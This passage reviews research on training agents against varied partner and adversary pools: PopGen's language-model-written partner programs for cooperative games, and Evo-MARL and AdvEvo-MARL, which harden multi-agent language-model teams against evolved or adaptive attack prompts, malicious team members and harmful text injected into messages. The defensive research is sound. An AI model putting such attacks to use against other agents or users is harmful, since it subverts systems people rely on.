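*POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original question because it uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network with a pool of programs written by a language model. However, the games are cooperative, so the unseen players are partners with unfamiliar habits rather than opponents.

A language model first describes many more styles of play than the method needs, in plain language, and selects the most sensible ones. It writes a program for each style, then judges from screenshots and other records of play whether the program matches the description. If it doesn't, the program goes back for revision. The learner trains with PPO against the finished programs, which stay fixed, and the partners it handles worst appear more often.

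In Overcooked, one of the four games, two cooks fetch onions, make soup and serve it. Teiletche and colleagues varied the number of different partners in the pool from one to eight. Every pool had eight places, with copies filling any left over, and the training budget stayed the same. They generated five new pools for each number of different partners.

Every learner trained with only one or two different partners failed almost completely with at least one held-out partner. With three or more training partners, the average reward with the worst held-out partner rose sharply, peaking at 39. The average reward across all held-out partners rose by 34% when the fourth training partner was added and then levelled off, as did the variety of the descriptions.

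This illustrates the covering argument and avoids a problem in Vinitsky and colleagues' robot experiment, where each extra adversary left less training for the others. A partner written as code needs no training, so adding more partners doesn't leave any of them undertrained.

The main comparison was between PopGen and four pools of partners trained by reinforcement learning. "Separate runs" means agents from independent self-play runs, and the next method adds copies of those agents saved earlier in training. MEP rewards partners for varied actions, while CoMeDi looks for partners that work badly with those already in the pool. The table gives each learner's average reward with its worst held-out partner, and the standard deviation over five runs.

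| Training partners | Rendezvous | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 31.2 ± 44.6 |
| Separate runs | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 1.04 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Separate runs and earlier copies | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 1.07 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| MEP | 0.62 ± 0.57 | 0.68 ± 0.14 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 2.3 ± 3.7 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 ± 0.52 | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 0.64 ± 0.21 | 11.2 ± 0.5 |

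PopGen has the highest average in every column, but it clearly leads all the other methods only in the hunting game. In Overcooked, the spread between runs is larger than the average, so some PopGen learners must have done very badly with their worst partner. The language model writes a different pool each time, and a user who generates only one may get a poor one.

Most partners in the self-play pools fetched the onions themselves, so the learner rarely had to. When paired with a new partner that did not fetch onions, it did not fetch any either. Adding more partners from the same source would have left the same gap in its training. The PopGen learner divided its work almost evenly among the four kitchen tasks and switched roles to suit its partner.

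Teiletche and colleagues also compared programs with trained networks as partners. To make the networks, they had the language model write reward functions from the same descriptions, then trained a network on each. The programs matched their descriptions in 66% of the judged games and the networks in 43%. Learners trained with the programs also earned more with held-out partners in all four games. These results are useful evidence for using programs to fill a reinforcement-learning training pool.

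People specified the held-out partners' scripts without a language model, so these are outside partners. It is uncertain whether the result carries over to opponents. Three or four styles may be enough for partners to divide the work in a kitchen, but an opponent has a reason to look for a style missing from the training pool.

### Language-model agents trained against changing attacks

When the learner is a language model, its opponents can be pieces of text, such as the evolved attack prompts in *Evo-MARL*. That method rewards its team of agents for correct answers as well as safe ones.

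With models of 1.5 billion parameters, training cut the share of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a published set of tests, from 69% to 48%. On two other sets, the share fell from 23% to 17% and from 17% to 13%. Teams built from models twice as large improved by five to eight percentage points on the three sets. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose slightly, so the agents had not become safer just by refusing tasks.

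The teams trained on evolved prompts, while the test attacks came from published collections, so the attacks count as outside opponents. But *Evo-MARL* compares its trained teams only with untrained ones, so the comparison doesn't show that evolution caused the improvement. Training on a fixed list of attacks might have achieved the same result.

*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same group, made that comparison but replaced evolution with learning. Its attacker models first learned from examples and were then trained by reinforcement learning alongside the defenders. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* groups this method with AlphaStar's league, as methods that put an agent under pressure from several adversaries.

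Pan and colleagues also trained defenders against a fixed pool of attack prompts. Compared with these, defenders trained against adapting attackers had a 12% lower attack success rate on the test in which one agent in the team turns malicious. The advantage was marginal on the other two tests, which insert harmful text into the agents' messages or the user's instructions.

The attackers' prompts became more varied late in training, and Pan and colleagues suggest that this variety made the defenders more robust. The experiment can't confirm this, because the adapting attackers may also have become stronger. Separating the two effects would require a pool of attacks that are varied but no stronger than the fixed ones.
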